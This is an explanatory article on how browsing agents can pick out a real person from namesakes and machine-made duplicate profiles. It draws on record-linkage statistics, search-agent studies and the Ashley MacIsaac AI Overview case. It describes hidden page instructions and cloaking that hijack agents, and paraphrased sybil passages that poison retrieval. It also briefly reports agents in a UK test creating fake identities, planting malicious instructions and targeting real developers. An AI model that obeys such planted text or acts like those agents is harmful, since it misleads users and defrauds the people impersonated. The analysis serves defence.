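# How web-browsing agents can identify a real person among many synthetic copies

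## What does it mean for an agent to find the real person online?

Finding a person online means deciding which web pages, portfolios and accounts belong to that person. People do this when they look up a plumber or check a job applicant, and they increasingly delegate it to browsing agents, which are AI systems that search the web, open pages and then answer or act for a user. Shared names have always made the task difficult. Generative AI makes it harder because anyone can now easily produce a convincing biography, face and body of work, so an agent may find several pages presented as the same person's own. No published experiment appears to test agents on choosing between such pages. Most of the relevant evidence comes from related work on search agents, record matching, search manipulation and online fraud.

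The following case and any figures attached to it are fictional. A user asks an agent to find Mara Ellison, the illustrator of a picture book the user admires, and hire her for a book cover. There are five candidate profiles, meaning pages or accounts that might belong to her. One is Ellison's own portfolio site, which is plain and seldom updated. Three are synthetic duplicates, machine-made profiles presented as a particular real person's own. A single fraudster runs all three and has copied Ellison's biography and drawings onto them but replaced her email address. The fifth belongs to a namesake, a different real person with the same name, who paints murals in another city. The book's publisher also keeps a page about its illustrator, which neither Ellison nor the fraudster can edit. The agent starts with only Ellison's name, her trade and the book.

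### From a query to an answer

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) models a research agent that can only search the web, fetch a page or stop. A search returns a short list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet, the few lines of text that a search engine shows under a link. A fetch returns the content of a page. The agent repeats these actions until it has a pool of documents D. A language model f then writes a report r = f(q, D) from the user's request q and that pool. This scheme doesn't record which person each document describes, so the agent has to work that out along the way, and it can misidentify the person at every step.

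A query that gives only a name may point to several people. *mimeo* (2026) presents a tool that compiles an expert's public talks and writings into instructions for AI agents. Before gathering material, the tool runs one web search and asks a language model whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user picks the intended person, or, if no user is present, the program stops and prints the setting that would resolve the ambiguity. The check is meant to keep the tool from silently merging, say, an economist and a basketball coach. It suits namesakes with visibly different careers, but it would probably do little about Ellison's duplicates, because all three describe one illustrator with one career, leaving no ambiguity for the model to detect.

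Agents' later queries often contain words from the results of earlier ones. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and Coelho (2026) analysed 14.44 million search requests, grouped into 3.97 million sessions, that outside agents had sent to an open-source search service. On average, 54% of the terms agents added to a query had already appeared in the material they had retrieved. The measure counts matching words, so it cannot show that the retrieved text prompted the new terms, and the study covers searching in general, not mistaken identity. Still, it makes one kind of error plausible. If a duplicate gives Ellison an invented studio name and the agent puts that name into its next query, the results will favour any pages the fraudster has built around it.

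The list of results further limits what the agent sees. In the experiments of *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, each search returned at most ten results. If Ellison's site ranks eleventh, the agent will not see it unless another query brings it up. The results that do appear reach the agent mostly as snippets. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) measured how much of agents' context, the text a model has before it as it works, came from each type of source. Snippets filled 66–85% of it and opened pages only 2–16%, and the pattern also held on the open web. These shares don't measure influence, and one opened page may settle what a hundred snippets left open. But a snippet from a copied biography looks the same no matter who runs the page.

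Opening the page should help. *OpenResearcher* (2026) argues that agents that only search rely on incomplete snippets, and it gives its agent separate tools to open a document and to find a passage in it. How much this helps with identity depends on what the agent looks for. A text search for "Mara Ellison" finds a match on all five candidate profiles, so it can't distinguish them. In *LiveBrowseComp*, the tool that opens a page returns a summary tailored to the agent's stated goal. An agent that opens a portfolio to learn Ellison's rates might get the rates but miss a detail that would have exposed the duplicate, such as an email address unrelated to the site.

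The agent then merges what it has read, and may credit the illustrator with the muralist's commissions or count the fraudster's three sites as three independent sources that agree. The usual quality measures might not expose either mistake. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* scores a report on whether the retrieved documents support it, whether it is consistent across sources and whether it completes the task. A report that recommends the fraudster could score well on all three. Every statement would trace back to a page, the pages would agree because one party wrote them, and the user would get the contact address they asked for.

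Some specialised agents check identity as an explicit step. Banks screen customers against news reports of wrongdoing, where confusing two people with similar names can link a customer to someone else's crime. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) describes a screening agent that uses a language model to judge whether a document's content matches the target's identity, relying on what the model learned in training. That may be enough for a public figure, but the model probably knows almost nothing about a little-known illustrator that it could compare with the page.

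Finally, the agent answers or acts, and its software may limit how long it can search before doing so. In *LiveBrowseComp*, an agent that used up 250 steps or 256,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) received a prompt requiring a final response. A benchmark needs a rule like this, but in a hiring task the same rule could lead an agent that is still unsure to offer the job to the wrong person. It would be better for the agent to abstain, meaning that it declines to name a candidate because the evidence does not distinguish between them.

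Searching more does not reliably help. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, the weakest agent, gpt-oss-120b, searched the most, at 31.8 rounds per question, and answered 38.0% of questions correctly. The strongest, GLM 5.1, used 10.6 rounds. Across agents, the number of searches correlated with accuracy at −0.77. Weak agents may search more because they are struggling, so the correlation does not show that searching does harm. In one of the paper's cases, which is closer to the identity problem, GLM 5.1 misread a clue, committed to the misreading and named a Himalayan bird when the answer was in Idaho. Another model, Kimi K2.6, searched more broadly and answered correctly with almost the same number of searches. Agents can make this kind of mistake about people too. iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*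 that a model mistook two unconnected software developers for its targets because of coincidental matches.

### Identity, control and truth

A user who asks "Is this the real Mara Ellison?" is asking about identity, control and truth: whether these pages describe the same person, whether that person runs them, and whether their claims are correct. The identity question is an example of what computer scientists call entity resolution, deciding which records refer to the same person or thing. The answer can easily be yes to one question and no to another, as it is for these pages in the Ellison case.

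| Page | Does it describe the illustrator? | Does she control it? | Are its claims true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own site, if she has added a prize she never won | Yes | Yes | Not about the prize |
| A duplicate with her biography copied word for word | Yes | No | All but the contact details |
| The publisher's page about her | Yes | No | Yes |
| The muralist's site | No | No | Yes |

The duplicate is dangerous because so much of it is true. An agent that checks whether Ellison drew the picture book, or where she trained, will find genuine sources that confirm each point, but those sources don't show who will answer the email. The publisher's page is better evidence about Ellison than a candidate profile's own claims because she does not control it.

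Which question matters most depends on the task. Someone writing a short biography of Ellison needs the right person and true facts but doesn't need to know who owns the site, while someone hiring her mainly needs to know that she controls the contact account, because whoever reads the messages gets the brief and the money. *Watch Out For This Scam Impersonating Editors at Major Publishing Houses* (Strauss, 2026) describes a scam that exploits this difference. Writers received emails from supposed editors at large publishers who expressed interest in their work and asked whether they had a literary agent. A writer who looks up such an editor may well find a real person with a career at a real publisher, but that doesn't show who sent the email.

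Research on people search has concentrated on whether the information about a person is true. *PeopleSearchBench* (2026), which compares AI services that look for people matching a description, assumes that each result is a real person whose attributes need to be checked one by one. That assumption is sound for a recruiter searching for engineers by experience, but it fails when there is no real person behind a result, or when the person behind it is not the one named.

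### Four situations an agent can meet

Innocent namesakes, like the muralist and the illustrator, aren't trying to deceive anyone. The agent has to tell them apart, and ordinary details such as trade, city and dates of work will often be enough if it collects them. It rarely needs to check who controls each site or whether the site's claims are true.

Those details don't help an agent tell a person from a synthetic duplicate, because whoever makes the copy chooses them to match. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) explains why this has become practical. Cloned voices, forged documents and plausible social media personas used to take skill and time, so a persona that stayed consistent across platforms was some evidence of a real person. Generative AI has reduced the effort enough that an adversary can make thousands of variants and keep those that work. Ferrara is particularly worried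 about manufactured "credible witnesses", accounts that look consistent over time and across platforms. The paper argues from selected cases and does not measure how many such personas exist or how often anyone copies a person as obscure as Ellison.

Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in its *Incident Report* that an agent had "created multiple fake identities", but they did not describe these as copies of anyone. A widely noticed Hungarian story from August 2026 seems to overstate what happened. In its headline, *Valódi embereket megszemélyesítő álprofilokat hozott létre az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája*, Grica (2026) wrote that Anthropic's AI had created false profiles impersonating real people.

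Invented people with supporting profiles are much better documented. In July 2026 the journalist Maggie Harrison Dupré received an email from "June Barton", a publicist at a firm called VectorGuideHQ, who offered to introduce her to the founder of a wellness app named RiseGuide. *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) showed that Barton was invented, though the app was real. Barton's portrait, viewed at full size, still had the watermark of a website that generates faces. The VectorGuideHQ address redirected to Movchan Agency, a UK-based PR company that used a roster of such personas to pitch stories to journalists. RiseGuide's founder said the company had not known. An agent working from text snippets would probably have missed both the watermark and the redirect, because neither was in the text of the pitch.

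Invented people also get press coverage, and Rob Waugh of Press Gazette, a news industry trade publication, has reported several cases. In *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content*, Waugh (2026) found three widely published experts who appear not to exist. In *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist*, Waugh (2026) reported that several technology sites withdrew articles in September because they could not establish that the writers were real. A failed check does not prove that a writer was invented, but that same month, in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, Waugh (2026) showed that a much-quoted psychology expert was. The default instructions in *LiveBrowseComp* tell agents to prefer reputable institutions and high-quality journalism. This is sensible advice, but a search for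 the art therapist would have turned up well-known titles. If an agent only ranks candidate profiles, it will return one even when the person does not exist and every candidate is wrong.

A fake person can be partly invented and partly copied from a real one. *Recipe Scammers Are Using an AI-Generated Emily Blunt as a Slop Puppet* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) covers an investigation by Decrypt Ads, a startup that traces online advertising supply chains. Its researcher Zach Edwards first identified about 400 suspicious recipe sites under the names of fake chefs. He then used technical fingerprints to link hundreds more to them, for a total of roughly 2,100 domains, many apparently run by the same people. One site, AddCakes, introduces its baker as "Elena", a busy mother who wanted to connect with her roots, but her face is an AI-generated version of the actress Emily Blunt's. The site does not claim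 to be Blunt's, so an agent searching for her by name would have little reason to pick it. Ellison's fraudster also takes the real person's name and work.

In the remaining situation, the agent reaches the right page but still goes wrong because somebody has altered the page for machine readers. An intruder could add a line to Ellison's real site, invisible to human visitors, that directs AI agents to send contracts to a new address. An agent could then correctly trace the site to Ellison, confirm that she owns the domain, and still send the contract to the intruder. Cloaking, which means serving one version of a page to people and another to crawlers or agents, has the same effect. The evidence for this situation is the weakest of the four. AISI reports that in the UK test, an agent tried to plant malicious instructions where other automated systems might find and follow them. It was trying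 to get code executed, and nobody's portfolio was involved. The incident shows that an AI system will attempt the technique, but not how often anyone tries it on personal pages.

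## How can an agent tell apart people who share a name?

An agent can confuse the illustrator Mara Ellison with the muralist of the same name even when nobody is trying to deceive it. Statisticians and librarians worked on this problem long before browsing agents existed, because censuses, hospital files and library catalogues all contain people who share a name and people who appear under several names. Their methods can work well on records made in good faith, but someone who deliberately copies a record can defeat them.

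### From pages to people

An entity resolution system first gathers pairs of records that might describe the same person. It compares the fields in each pair, such as city and profession, and combines the results into a score. It then uses the scores to group the records by person.

The gathering step keeps the number of comparisons manageable. Choi (2026), in *Beyond coauthorship*, mapped transportation research using 120,323 papers by 168,090 authors, who form about 14 billion possible pairs. To look for people whom the database had listed twice, Choi considered only the 372 unmerged pairs that shared a surname, a first initial and at least two co-authors. A browsing agent narrows the field in a similar way when it searches for a name. But the system never compares the pairs it leaves out at this stage. If Ellison drew under another surname early in her career, a search for "Mara Ellison"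 may not bring up pages from that period.

The comparison step has to allow for differences in wording. "Illustrator" and "picture-book artist" should count as agreement even though they share no words. Similar wording can also mislead. Different transportation papers often use the same terms, so when Choi looked for duplicate copies of papers that lacked a common identifier, two records had to have closely matching titles, the same publication year and at least one author surname in common. A field that one record leaves blank should count neither for nor against a match, because a profile that doesn't mention a city gives no reason to think its owner lives somewhere else.

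Grouping records can turn one bad match into a much larger error. Suppose a festival programme prints the illustrator's biography beside a photograph of the muralist's wall. A system may link each woman's website to the programme because both resemble it, and then put all three records under one person even though the two sites contradict each other. In OpenAlex, the open database of scholarly work used in the study, Choi found a record that combined several researchers with the same name and listed more than 490 works from over 120 institutions. Choi kept a second record under that name separate because merging it would have made the confusion worse.

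### The Fellegi–Sunter model

Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter gave the scoring step its standard mathematical form in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). Their model uses two probabilities for each field: m, the chance that the field agrees when both records describe the same person, and u, the chance that it agrees when they describe different people. Agreement on a field multiplies the odds of a match by m/u, and disagreement multiplies them by (1 − m)/(1 − u).

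Even for a single person, m is usually below 1, because people move and change jobs, and sources make mistakes. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Research Note*, built an agent that compiles biographies of politicians and officials, but they could not establish from the sources whether one Luxembourg diplomat had studied in Freiburg or Bonn. An agent that took every such conflict as proof of two people would wrongly divide his biography between two people. The value of u depends mostly on how common a detail is. Two strangers may well both live in London, but they will seldom live in the same village.

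In the fictional case, the publisher's page gives Ellison's city, describes her as an illustrator and mentions her part-time job at a small design firm. The agent has found a profile headed "Mara Ellison" and needs to know whether it describes the same woman. Suppose she has 199 namesakes and the profile is equally likely to belong to any of the 200 people. The odds that it is hers are then 1:199 before the agent reads anything else. All the figures in this example, including those in the table, are invented.

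| Field | m | u | Effect on the odds if it agrees | Effect on the odds if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 0.9 | 0.01 | × 90 | × 0.10 |
| Profession | 0.95 | 0.02 | × 47.5 | × 0.05 |
| Employer | 0.8 | 0.001 | × 800 | × 0.20 |

If the city and profession both agree, the calculation is

1/199 × 90 × 47.5 ≈ 21.5

The odds are now about 21.5:1 that the profile is Ellison's, a probability of 96%. Counting people gives the same answer. Of the 199 namesakes, an average of about 0.04 (199 × 0.01 × 0.02) would match both fields by chance. Ellison's own profile would match both with a probability of about 0.86 (0.9 × 0.95), which is about 21.5 times as much.

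If the employer also matches, the odds rise 800-fold to about 17,000:1. If the profile names a different employer, they fall to about 4.3:1, or 81%. A match changes the odds far more than a mismatch does because few strangers work at the same small firm, while many people change jobs. If the profile names no employer, the odds stay at 21.5:1.

Fellegi and Sunter's rule compares the combined ratio with two thresholds. Pairs above the upper threshold count as matches, pairs below the lower one count as non-matches, and a clerk reviews the rest. They proved that, for any chosen limits on false matches and missed matches, this rule leaves the fewest pairs for the clerk to review. Instead of sending the uncertain pairs to a clerk, a browsing agent can look for another detail or ask the user which person they mean.

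The multiplication is valid only if the fields are independent, meaning that agreement on one doesn't make agreement on another more likely, both among pairs of records for the same person and among pairs for different people. Real biographies often violate this assumption. Suppose everyone at Ellison's design firm is an illustrator who lives in the same city. A namesake who worked there would then match on city and profession too, so those two fields would add no evidence beyond the employer match. The correct odds would be 800/199, or about 4:1 (a probability of 80%), but the agent would have calculated 17,000:1 by multiplying all three. One remedy is to treat closely related fields as a single field, but the agent first has to notice that they are related.

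The starting odds can also be wrong. An agent that gives each of the 200 people an equal chance overlooks that some of them appear online much more than others. If the muralist has forty pages and the illustrator has two, a page picked from the search results is much more likely to be the muralist's. The agent also rarely knows how many people share the name, partly because some may not appear online at all.

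Statisticians estimate m and u from hand-labelled pairs, or use algorithms to infer them from a large unlabelled collection. An agent looking for one illustrator has neither kind of data, so any values it used would be guesses. It can still use the model to decide what to look for. A rare detail that seldom changes, such as a birthplace in a small town or the title of an obscure first book, is stronger evidence than several common ones. Five pages that describe Mara Ellison as a creative professional who loves colour barely help distinguish her from others with the same name.

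### Web People Search and ORCID

The Web People Search evaluations, held in 2007, 2009 and 2010, applied entity resolution to ordinary search results. In the first, research teams received roughly the top hundred results for each of a set of personal names and had to group the pages by person. Their systems typically compared the words on the pages and the people, places and organisations mentioned, then clustered the most similar pages. The 2009 round added the task of extracting details such as occupation and affiliation. The 2010 round also included a task in which systems had to decide whether a tweet containing a company name such as "Apple" was about the company.

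The last round was in 2010. Today's language models can read a biography far better than those systems could, but the task has hardly changed. An agent that finds five pages about people called Mara Ellison still has to decide how many people they describe. It usually doesn't have to finish the sorting, because a user who wants to hire the illustrator doesn't care whether the remaining pages belong to one muralist or two. The evaluations covered people who shared a name by accident and did not test whether systems could detect impostors.

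Persistent identifiers avoid much of this guesswork. ORCID, a non-profit registry that opened in 2012, gives researchers a 16-digit number that they can attach to their publications. Two papers with the same number should have the same author, even if the journals spell the name differently. In the model's terms, u is close to zero because two different people should almost never share an ORCID, so agreement is very strong evidence of a match.

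ORCID's usefulness depends on how many people use it and how accurately databases record it. In Choi's collection, 56.9% of authors had an ORCID. The study's software merged OpenAlex records that had the same ORCID but different versions of a name, which folded 4,543 surplus records into 3,567 authors. Other cases were harder. Many authors had published for years before they registered, and OpenAlex then created a new record for them without connecting their earlier papers. Some had registered twice through different institutions' portals. OpenAlex had also attached the wrong ORCID to some established researchers. Two records with different ORCIDs may therefore describe the same person, and an agent should be cautious about treating two records with the same ORCID as one person if everything else on them conflicts.

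Where an ORCID was missing, the most common remaining problem was telling apart researchers with common East Asian surnames. At Tongji University in Shanghai, different transportation researchers with the same name shared three or four co-authors. Shared co-authors are normally good evidence of a single person, but they are much weaker evidence within one department, where people often write papers with the same colleagues.

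Most people outside research, probably including an illustrator like Ellison, have no ORCID. Library catalogues and rights organisations use other identifiers, such as the International Standard Name Identifier (ISNI), which covers authors, artists and performers. If the publisher's catalogue and a candidate profile listed the same ISNI for Ellison, an agent could connect them without relying on her name. Few personal websites display an ISNI, so the agent will usually have to compare cities, jobs and dates instead.

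### Language models as matchers

Language models can compare details that older software would have needed special rules for. A model can recognise that two job titles mean roughly the same thing, extract a birthplace from a paragraph in Greek, or detect that one person could not have held two posts at once. How well it separates namesakes depends heavily on whether it has such details.

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, tested whether models could tell apart people from the Mongol Empire and its neighbours, whose names survive in many languages and spellings. Each question gave a model two mentions of a name, and the model could answer that they referred to the same person, that they referred to different people, or that the evidence was insufficient. In five pairs, the names were identical but belonged to different people, such as two women called Oghul Qaimish. Given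 only the names, five models got all 25 answers on these pairs wrong. When they also received historical evidence from the source of each mention, they got 24 right and declined to answer the other.

Nobody could have separated those pairs from the names alone, so the first result mainly shows that the models didn't compensate with outside knowledge. The improvement is more informative, though it comes from only five pairs of names. Across the wider test, source evidence raised the models' accuracy by 13 to 94 percentage points. When Chen and Zhang deliberately attached descriptions to the wrong mentions, and told the models so, accuracy was much lower than with the correct evidence. A browsing agent should therefore record which page each detail came from. If its notes attach the muralist's city to the illustrator's site, its later comparisons will rely on false information.

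Names sometimes made the answers worse. One small model, Qwen3-8B, correctly told ten pairs of people apart when it saw only their descriptions, but treated each pair as one person once the names were restored. Every candidate profile in a people search has the right name, so a browsing agent may make the same mistake. Having a model compare the biographies with the names removed might help, although one small model's errors are weak evidence for that.

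Zhu and colleagues built a biography agent that had to find its own evidence. Before it searched, it received each official's full name, birth year, nationality and known offices, along with any documented aliases and spellings in other alphabets. When the researchers ran it on many officials, each official had a separate workspace, so facts about one could not end up in another's biography.

One of its targets was Christos P. Panagopoulos, a Greek career diplomat born in 1954 who was ambassador to the United States from 2012 to 2016. He had no Wikipedia page, and a plain search for his name prominently returned a physicist called Christos Panagopoulos. The agent ran 20 rounds of searches that returned 245 results. It identified the diplomat by his middle initial, birthplace, legal education, title and the dates of his postings. It kept 25 sources, none of them about the physicist, and the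 evidence supported every claim the researchers checked in the finished biography.

The researchers chose this single case as an illustration, and the two men's careers were easy to tell apart. The agent also knew much about its target before it started, whereas the user looking for Ellison supplied only a name, a trade and a book. To start with comparable information, an agent would have to collect Ellison's city and career dates from the publisher's page before looking at any candidate profile.

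In the full experiment, Zhu and colleagues studied 398 officials in the United States and other wealthy countries, comparing biographies based on the agent's research with biographies that a model extracted from Wikipedia. The agent's versions recovered 17.4 percentage points more of the known facts, but the share of their claims that were correct was 5.1 points lower. About 90% of the agent's claims were correct. The rest include wrong dates and misread job titles as well as facts about namesakes, so the error rate is only a loose upper limit on how often the agent mixed people up. Wikipedia's editors have already decided whom each page is about, while an agent on the open web has to decide this for every source.

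Telling people apart was harder in Choi's study, because they worked in the same field and often with the same colleagues. Choi gave the 372 pairs of author records to two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet. For each pair, the models received the names, whether each author had an ORCID, the journals they mostly published in, three paper titles and the surnames of shared co-authors. Each model labelled the pair "same", "different" or "unsure" and gave its confidence.

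The models gave the same answer for 157 of the 372 pairs (42%), but for 96 of those both were unsure. They agreed on a definite answer for only 61 pairs, calling 37 the same person and 24 different people. Haiku was unsure on 285 pairs and Sonnet on 111. They contradicted each other on 11 pairs, and each time Sonnet called the two authors the same person while Haiku called them different people. Choi didn't establish the correct answer for all 372 pairs, so we can't tell from the study which model was more accurate or whether Haiku was too cautious.

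Choi checked the seven pairs that both models had confidently called the same person. Six were the same person, such as an author who sometimes used a middle initial. The seventh was Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, two people whose Korean given names are clearly different but start with the same letter. According to Choi, their shared co-authors had misled both models. Choi had selected only pairs with at least two co-authors in common, so the overlap was weaker evidence than it looked. People in one laboratory also often share several co-authors, so these matches are not independent, as in the design-firm example, and each additional one adds little evidence.

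The models' agreement was also weaker evidence than it might seem. Both came from one company and had received the same summary of each pair, so a misleading detail could lead both to the same wrong answer. Asking a second model to confirm that a profile belongs to Ellison may catch a misreading, but it adds no new information about her. Opening a page the agent hasn't read yet would probably help more.

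### A merged biography

In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after its leaders saw a Google AI Overview, a machine-written summary that can appear at the top of search results, that falsely described him as a sex offender. According to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025), the summary had combined his biography with that of another man with the same surname, who appeared to live in Newfoundland and Labrador.

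In Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him*, MacIsaac said the summary contained false statements that he had been convicted of sexual assault, internet luring and other offences, and that he was on the national sex offender registry. The First Nation publicly apologised to him. Its executive director called the episode "the result of mistaken identity caused by an AI error" in a letter that The Globe and Mail quoted.

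Google did not explain how it had confused the two men. Its spokesperson said that the company learns from cases where its features misinterpret web content or miss context. The press reports mention only two things the men had in common, their surname and a connection to Atlantic Canada. MacIsaac is a familiar name there, particularly in Cape Breton, where the fiddler comes from, so two unrelated men could easily match on both. In the Fellegi–Sunter model, u would be high and the match would count for little. Comparing their professions or home towns would probably have been enough to tell them apart.

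Within days, searching for MacIsaac's name alone no longer produced a biography, but searching for his name together with a town connected to the other man still produced a summary stating that he had been "convicted of sexual assault". That result later disappeared too. A likely explanation is that the town brought up articles about the other man, and the system then attached them to the name in the query. A browsing agent could cause the same mix-up by reusing details from its notes in later queries.

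Checking the summary against its sources might not have revealed the problem. By MacIsaac's account, the claims came from online articles about the other man, so each charge could be traced to an article that was correct about the person it described. The error arose only when software attached those articles to the fiddler's name. A useful check would have involved identifying the person each article was about before checking whether it supported the claim.

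In February 2026 MacIsaac sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice for $1.5 million. According to a Canadian Press story carried by CKOM, he alleged in his statement of claim that the AI Overview had a defective design, that Google knew or should have known it could return false information, and that Google had never apologised. But in an early report in the Lethbridge Herald (2025), MacIsaac said that Google had apologised for the errors.

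Howard Winkler, a defamation lawyer who wasn't involved in Ashley MacIsaac's lawsuit against Google, thought it could settle an important question about who counts as the publisher of an AI summary. Canada's Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that merely linking to a defamatory statement does not amount to publishing it, which has protected search engines. Winkler argued in National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) that a company whose software writes its own summary would find it hard to deny being the publisher. By May 2026, Google's summaries about MacIsaac mentioned the earlier errors, and searching for the other man's offences produced a warning that they had been wrongly linked to MacIsaac.

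CBC's *Musician Ashley MacIsaac ends lawsuit over Google AI summary* (2026) reported in August that MacIsaac had dropped the case, so no court ruled on his allegations about the design of the AI Overview or Google's responsibility for it. Ridder's *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (2026) reported that the notice of discontinuance, dated July 29, gave no reason, and that neither MacIsaac nor Google answered questions about it.

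## Why do matching and counting fail when profiles are copied on purpose?

The Fellegi–Sunter model can separate namesakes because strangers rarely share several details by chance. This doesn't work when a fraudster copies Mara Ellison's biography, because the fake profile deliberately shares her details. Counting how many pages agree doesn't help either, because one person can make as many pages as they like.

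### One real page and eleven copies

Suppose the fraudster in the fictional case runs eleven duplicates instead of three. After ruling out the muralist, the agent has twelve pages headed "Mara Ellison", one of which is hers. It again compares each page with the publisher's page on city, profession and employer. The figures are invented, and m, the chance that Ellison's own page agrees, has the same values as in the earlier example.

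The fraudster has copied all three details from the publisher's page, so u, the chance that a wrong page agrees, rises to about 1 for each.

| Field | m | u for a namesake | Effect of a match | u for a copy | Effect of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 0.9 | 0.01 | × 90 | 1 | × 0.9 |
| Profession | 0.95 | 0.02 | × 47.5 | 1 | × 0.95 |
| Employer | 0.8 | 0.001 | × 800 | 1 | × 0.8 |
| All three | 0.684 | 0.0000002 | × 3,420,000 | 1 | × 0.684 |

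Before the comparison, the odds that any one page is Ellison's are 1:11, a probability of 8.3%. If a page agrees on all three fields, the calculation is

1/11 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.684/11 ≈ 0.062

which is a probability of about 6%. Against namesakes, the same three matches produced odds of about 17,000:1 in the page's favour.

A page that matches the publisher perfectly is slightly less likely to be Ellison's. She seldom updates her site, so it might still name a former employer, whereas the copies always match the publisher. This applies only when the agent judges a page on its own. If it checks all twelve pages and they all agree, each again has a one-in-twelve chance of being hers, because nothing distinguishes them.

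A mismatch can be more informative than a match. Suppose the fraudster occasionally makes a mistake, so each field in a copy matches 99% of the time. A page that matches on city and profession but names a different employer then has about a 61% chance of being the real one (odds of about 1.6:1). Preferring pages with out-of-date details would still be unwise, because a fraudster could easily add an old employer to every copy. And if the fraudster had copied Ellison's own site instead of the publisher's page, the copies would repeat her outdated details, and comparing them would not help the agent identify her site.

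An agent usually won't know whether anyone has copied the person it is looking for, but even a small chance of copying greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose that one wrong page in a hundred is a deliberate copy and the others belong to unrelated namesakes. A wrong page then matches all three fields about 1% of the time, almost always because it is a copy. The three matches multiply the odds by about 68 (0.684/0.01) instead of 3,420,000. Adding her birthplace, art school and first book wouldn't help, because the fraudster can copy those too, so no number of matching public details can multiply the odds by more than 100.

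To separate the candidates, the agent needs a feature that is hard to copy. Suppose publishers link to an illustrator's real site 60% of the time, and a fraudster gets such a link to a duplicate 0.5% of the time. A link from the publisher multiplies the odds that a site is real by 120, from 1:11 to about 11:1, or a probability of 92%. One link that the fraudster can't easily obtain is stronger evidence than any number of matching facts. A polished biography or a large body of work might once have served the same purpose, but generative AI has made both easy to produce.

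Checking claims can also cost much more than producing them. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used seven language models to produce 5,880 misleading articles on subjects such as health, politics and finance. For articles that were demanding to verify, having an AI agent check them cost 3 to 169 times as much as producing them. These were news-style articles, not profiles. An agent that checked every claim on all twelve Ellison pages would mostly confirm facts that the fraudster had copied correctly.

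### Counting makers instead of pages

Suppose the agent wants Ellison's email address. Eleven pages give the fraudster's address and one gives hers. If the agent treats each page as an independent source that is right four times out of five, each page multiplies the odds in favour of its address by 4 (0.8/0.2). One of the fraudster's pages cancels out Ellison's, and the other ten make the odds 4¹⁰, or more than a million to one, in favour of the wrong address.

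But the eleven pages aren't independent. One person chose the address on all of them, so they all repeat the same error. The agent should count them as one source. That leaves one source against another, with even odds, so the agent needs better evidence to identify Ellison's address. Repetition is a particular risk because it can override a language model's preference for more reliable sources.

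Honest pages can depend on each other too. A bookshop, a library and a festival may all reprint Ellison's biography from her publisher's page. If the publisher got her birthplace wrong, all four pages will be wrong, so they should count as one source for her birthplace. But the bookshop might also report that she signed books there in May, which it knows first-hand. An agent therefore has to check where each claim came from, rather than label whole websites as dependent or independent.

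It also has to work out which pages share a maker, and fraudsters have every reason to hide this.

### Copies in different words

Shared wording is the most obvious sign that two pages have a common origin, but a language model can easily remove it by writing each page differently. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) tests how much this helps an attacker. A sybil is one of many identities that a single party runs and presents as independent, though here the term refers to passages of text. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means finding relevant passages in a collection and having a language model answer from them.

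The imagined attacker could add to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages but couldn't alter the existing ones. For each question, a language model wrote six passages of about 100 words each, all intended to support the same false answer. In the varied sets, the passages were worded differently. For comparison, Lee and Kim also made sets of six nearly identical passages.

A simple filter measured word overlap by dividing the number of distinct words that two passages share by the number that appear in either. Two passages with the same words score 1, while pairs in the varied sets averaged about 0.3. With the threshold at 0.6, the filter flagged all of the near-identical sets and none of the varied ones.

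Lee and Kim also tried a filter based on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning. This filter can recognise paraphrases, but genuine passages about the same topic also have similar meanings. The filter caught all the near-identical sets at every threshold, but it involved a trade-off for the varied sets.

| Similarity threshold | Varied sets caught | Genuine same-topic pairs wrongly flagged |
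|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The trade-off could be worse in a search for a person, because every genuine page describes the same career and books. A filter strict enough to catch the duplicates would probably also flag Ellison's own site, since the duplicates are copies of it. The filter could show that the pages belong together but not which one came first.

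Variety also made the false answer more persuasive. Lee and Kim gave the model Qwen2.5-72B ten passages for each of 500 questions. Six were planted, two supported the correct answer and two were filler. They sorted its responses into four outcomes. The last column of the table shows the equivalent of each in the search for Ellison, which they did not test.

| Outcome | Near-identical passages | Varied passages | In the search for Ellison |
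|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 16.4% | 19.2% | The agent names her own site |
| Attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% | It names a duplicate |
| Abstention | 38.2% | 30.8% | It declines to name a candidate |
| Other error | 41.4% | 27.2% | It names the muralist |

The attacker's answer became almost six times as common when the passages varied. Lee and Kim plausibly suggest that varied passages look like independent evidence, but the experiment didn't isolate the reason. Near-identical passages seldom persuaded the model of the false answer, but they were still harmful, because the model answered correctly less than a fifth of the time.

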